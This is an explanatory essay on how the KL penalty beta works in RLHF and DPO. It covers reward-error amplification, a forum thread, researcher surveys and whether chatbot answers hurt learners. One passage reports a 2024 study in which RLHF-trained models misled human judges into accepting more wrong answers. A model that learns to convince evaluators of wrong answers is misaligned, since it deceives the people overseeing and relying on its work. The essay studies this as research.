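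An explanatory reply works out which probabilities maximise the objective. Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, which the starting model gives equally often. Let their rewards be *a* and *b*, and let *p* be the probability of A after training. The objective is then

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* − β[*p* log(2*p*) + (1 − *p*) log(2(1 − *p*))].

At the best value of *p*, a small change in *p* no longer raises the total. Setting the slope to zero gives *a* − *b* = β log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and therefore

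*p*/(1 − *p*) = exp((*a* − *b*)/β).

The same reasoning works for any number of answers and any starting probabilities. The best probability for an answer is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β).

If A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0, a beta of 1 makes A e times as likely as B, which gives A a probability of about 73 percent. A beta of 0.1 makes A e¹⁰ times as likely, which raises its probability to about 99.995 percent. In the last column below, the two answers are instead equally good, but the reward model mistakenly gives one an extra 0.2.

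| Beta | Share for an answer that is better by 1 | Share for an answer overrated by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 88% |
| 0.05 | Over 99.9999% | 98% |

A small beta magnifies errors in the reward because the formula divides every reward gap by beta, including mistaken ones. The error barely matters at a beta of 1, but at 0.05 the model gives the overrated answer almost every time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists several sources of error, including reward models that cannot fit people's preferences and ones that overfit their training data.

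The learner can also predict what happens to rare answers. Suppose the starting model gives a strange answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores it 1 point too high relative to other answers. At a beta of 0.1, the strange answer's share of outputs rises to about 2 percent, which a developer reading a few samples might miss. At 0.05, it rises to 99.8 percent. If the starting model never gives an answer, no beta can make it appear, because its starting probability is zero and multiplying that by anything still gives zero.

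In RLHF, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta. A beta that worked in another project is therefore a poor guide unless the two reward models use similar scales. Describing beta as a setting that "balances alignment and performance" gives readers no reason to check the scale.

### What the formula predicts about DPO and recent practice

In DPO, people's choices determine the reward gap between two answers. If 73 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, the gap is 1. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, a beta of 1 should produce a model that gives A 73 percent of the time, and a beta of 0.1 should produce one that gives A nearly always. In practice, many datasets contain only one judgement for each pair, so the training loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and the result also depends on when the developer stops training.

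Starting probabilities matter in DPO too. Suppose the starting model gives the worse answer 100 times as often as the better one, and the true reward gap is again 1. At a beta of 0.5, the better answer's relative odds rise only by a factor of 7.4, so the best model under the RLHF objective still gives the worse answer about 14 times as often. At 0.1, it gives the better answer about 220 times as often. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that in cases like the one at 0.5, DPO stops pursuing the same objective as RLHF, with "no indication in the loss curve that anything is wrong". DPO's loss measures how much the preferred answer has gained on the rejected one since training began, so it can improve while the rejected answer remains more likely.

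*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives another reason to expect different results from DPO and RLHF. In theory, DPO matches RLHF only if the language model can represent the best set of probabilities. If the model can't, RLHF can still find the best version it can represent, while DPO may find a worse one. Someone who has learned that DPO is "RLHF without the reward model" would have no reason to expect this difference.

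Lambert's *Lecture 10* (2026) reports that the developers of several models for tool-using agents, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, recently dropped the KL penalty entirely, and the formula also helps explain why. Many of these systems learn from rewards that a program can verify, such as by running code, and Lambert says these are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. With fewer reward errors to magnify, developers have less need for a large beta.

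That does not settle every practical question about the penalty. Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward while they were developing TMax, a training recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. They set beta to zero. Their runs became less stable when the agent took more than 10 turns, a problem that could not have been predicted from the two-answer example.

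### A real thread about beta

In the Hugging Face forum thread *DPOConfig*, Kathi asked how DPO can work with a loss function that uses only the preferred answers. Kathi had tried a DPO-style loss, and the plots looked good but the model's output was repetitive. A helper wrote "Hmm… idk…" and then posted a long reply with headings, six numbered points and six suggested changes. The reply's style suggests that a chatbot wrote it, although nobody in the thread says so.

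The reply began by describing a real mechanism. Such losses widen the gap between the probabilities of two answers without necessarily making the preferred one more likely. For example, training might cut the preferred answer from 10 percent to 5 percent and the rejected one from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. The preferred answer is now 50 times as likely as the rejected one, but the probability of all other text has risen from 80 to about 95 percent, and some of that text may be bad. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used training library, explains that DPO typically works more by making rejected answers less likely than by making preferred ones more likely.

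Kathi replied "I get it" but was still puzzled about beta. Models trained with different betas produced similar output, yet the plotted rewards rose with beta. Kathi suspected, correctly, that beta has no effect on training with the loss that uses only preferred answers. The helper answered, "Seems right."

A fuller answer would have explained how the plotted values relate to the models. The plotted reward is beta times the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied an answer's probability. If that logarithm is 2, the plot shows 0.2 at a beta of 0.1 and 1.0 at a beta of 0.5 for the same model. The long reply mentioned that the plotted values were "scaled by β", but only in one bullet point among many.

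The thread therefore isn't a simple case of machine text failing to explain and people doing better. The long reply explained more than the short one, but its explanation of beta was easy to miss. A satisfied response also reveals little about whether a learner has understood, since Kathi wrote "I get it" and then described a still-unsolved problem in the next few sentences.

### Where people ask about alignment techniques

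Stack Overflow is no longer a likely place for questions about alignment techniques. In *AI's Share of a Shrinking Question Market*, Poleg finds that questions tagged "machine-learning" have become a larger share of the site's total, but the total has collapsed. Cornelißen counted 969 new questions for September 2026, so even if one in ten had that tag, fewer than 100 were about machine learning. The growth in AI topics may also have little to do with training methods. The tags that Han and colleagues found alongside "openai-api", such as "langchain", mostly suggest that people are building applications with existing models.

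The forums of Hugging Face and DeepLearning.AI are closer to the subject, but many of their questions concern software. In *Fine-tune a SFT model with direct preference optimization (DPO) Notebook*, a learner following a workshop asks why the program rejects beta as a setting. The learner has put it in a general training configuration that doesn't accept it. Someone can fix that error and train a model without asking what beta does.

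People now also take questions about the mathematics directly to those who teach it. Lambert's *Q&A 2* responds to questions and corrections from GitHub, Discord and YouTube comments. One reader on GitHub noticed that a derivation of the reward model's loss skipped a step. It maximised the probability of a single human choice, but training averages over a dataset, and the logarithm has to be taken before averaging. Lambert corrected the book and the slides. A private chat cannot provide this kind of public correction, and this one happened without a question-and-answer site.

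LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers post, hosts longer arguments. GreaterWrong's *RLHF*, an index of LessWrong posts on the subject, includes Paul Christiano's January 2023 essay on the impact of RLHF research (102 comments) and a compendium of problems with RLHF (16 comments). Essays like these are more about what RLHF can achieve than how to set it up. The Alignment Forum, a related site for researchers, has a similar focus.

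Nobody appears to have counted the questions about RLHF or DPO that people post on these sites, on Reddit or on the PyTorch forum. Without such a count, no one can say what share of the answers is machine-generated.

### What surveys of researchers have measured

The closest evidence on practitioners' knowledge comes from Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and received 111 responses. About 9 percent of respondents were AI safety researchers. The survey asked people to rate how well they knew four ideas from AI safety:

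| Idea | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence (very different goals lead to similar subgoals, such as self-preservation) | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (AI should pursue what a wiser humanity would want) | 77% | 8% |

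The abstract incorrectly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence at all. The share must be at least 37 percent, because that many knew at least a little about it.

These figures show that many machine learning researchers do not know the vocabulary of AI safety, but the survey did not cover RLHF or DPO. A researcher could train models with DPO every day without needing the term "coherent extrapolated volition". Among respondents, 43 percent had also never heard of empirical risk minimization, a basic concept in machine learning theory, or knew it only by name. Specialists may simply not know the terms that other specialists use.

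Self-ratings are a poor test of understanding, as the experiments with zippers showed. A better survey would ask people to predict something. If a beta of 1 gives the better of two equally likely answers a 73 percent probability, what probability will a beta of 0.5 give it? Someone who knows the formula can work out that the odds rise from e to e², a probability of 88 percent, while someone who knows only that beta "balances" two things would have to guess.

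An earlier survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found that machine learning researchers were moderately familiar with AI safety on average. Only 3 percent were "not familiar at all" with it, and 15 percent were "very familiar". Comparing these results with Field's can't show whether knowledge has declined since chatbots arrived, because the questions were too different. The 2021 survey defined AI safety broadly, to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, while Field asked about specific theoretical terms.

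### The argument for harm

The argument that generated answers harm alignment work needs all four of these claims to be true: learners read the answers, the answers do not explain the technique, learners do not notice, and the gap in their understanding changes what they build.

Learners certainly encounter machine-generated answers, since most programmers in Stack Overflow's surveys ask an AI for help, but they mostly get these answers in private chats. The only evidence that learners encounter generated answers about alignment on public forums is individual threads such as Kathi's, where it is uncertain whether a machine wrote the answers.

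It is less clear whether the answers fail to explain. Models often write too much, as the engineers who compared answers about circuit design found, and a long list of possibilities can make it hard to find the one mechanism that matters. But a learner who asks a current chatbot to derive the effect of beta will very probably get a correct derivation. Whether learners get an explanation may depend on how they ask, and someone who only wants to make a training script run has little reason to ask for a derivation.

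There is better evidence that people overlook problems in fluent answers, although it concerns errors and not missing explanations. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested people's ability to judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. These are the shares of wrong answers that they accepted as correct:

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
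| Answering questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The result is an example of the reward errors described in the section on beta. If people sometimes choose a convincing wrong answer over a correct one, a reward model trained on their choices will overrate convincing answers, and training against it will produce more of them. The study is from 2024. Newer models make fewer errors, so readers today may accept fewer wrong answers even if they are no better at spotting them.

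A missing explanation may be easier to notice than a wrong one. In the Trio experiment, some developers who had used the assistant knew they had gaps in their understanding. Anyone who tries to use the "balances" reply to choose a value for beta should soon realise it doesn't help.

The last step, from a gap in understanding to different work, has the least support, though it could plausibly happen. The documentation for EasyDeL, another training library, describes beta as controlling how far the model moves from its starting point, but then adds that "Higher values make training focus more on preference matching". Most readers would think this means a higher beta makes the model follow people's preferences more strongly, which is backwards. In the earlier example, where the worse answer starts out 100 times as likely as the better one, a developer who raised beta from 0.1 to 0.5 for this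 reason would get a model that usually gives the worse answer instead of one that nearly always gives the better one.

A careful developer would probably catch this by training with several values of beta and comparing the results. Libraries also supply a default, so people can often get reasonable results without knowing what beta means. An older version of the Hugging Face documentation sets beta to 0.1 in its example and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.5. The danger is greater when tests do not cover the failure, such as when the reward model overrates a rare answer. No study shows how often such failures happen or whether a better understanding of beta would prevent them.

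Field's survey provides only indirect evidence on this step. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in those views. Interest in AI safety could also come first and lead people to learn the terms. Reading one of four randomly assigned short passages about AI or technological risk did not significantly change respondents' opinions. These results concern beliefs about risk, and the survey did not examine anyone's technical work.

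### The case against

People who want to understand RLHF have good alternatives to forum answers. Rafailov and colleagues' paper derives the formula for beta, and Lambert's textbook goes through the algebra line by line. Five of the textbook's chapters end with experiments to run and vary. Lambert recommends starting with the chapters on DPO or on training from example answers, because their code needs no separate reward-model server. Someone who learns this way and uses a chatbot for difficult steps resembles the people in the learning trials who asked for explanations and did well.

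Most practitioners probably learn alignment techniques from papers, courses and code, but no survey appears to have measured this. People who post corrections to a textbook's derivations are not typical. Others may copy a training script and ask a chatbot about the error messages without ever reading the paper.

A current model may also explain RLHF better than a typical forum reply. It can derive the formula, use the learner's own numbers and explain any step again. A reply of "Seems right" does none of these things, and even a library's official documentation can get the effect of beta backwards. A model's answer should be compared with what the learner would otherwise have received, which in a nearly inactive forum might be no answer at all.

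If practitioners do understand these techniques less well than they used to, DPO may be partly responsible. According to Lambert's *Lecture 6*, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open-source tools when the DPO paper came out in May 2023. DPO needed less computing power and was easier to program, so many more people could train models on preferences. Suppose 1,000 people once used such methods and 60 percent of them understood beta. If 5,000 newcomers join and 20 percent of them understand it, the overall share falls to 27 percent, even though nobody has forgotten anything and the number who understand it has risen from 600 to 1,600. People reading a survey could mistake this fall for damage done by chatbots.

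Understanding beta may also matter less than other kinds of knowledge. Lambert writes that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data. A developer who knows the formula but trains on careless human judgements will get a model that reproduces the carelessness, if beta is small enough for training to change the model much. Choosing good data also takes understanding, and a vague answer about why people's preferences can mislead a model might do more harm than one about beta.
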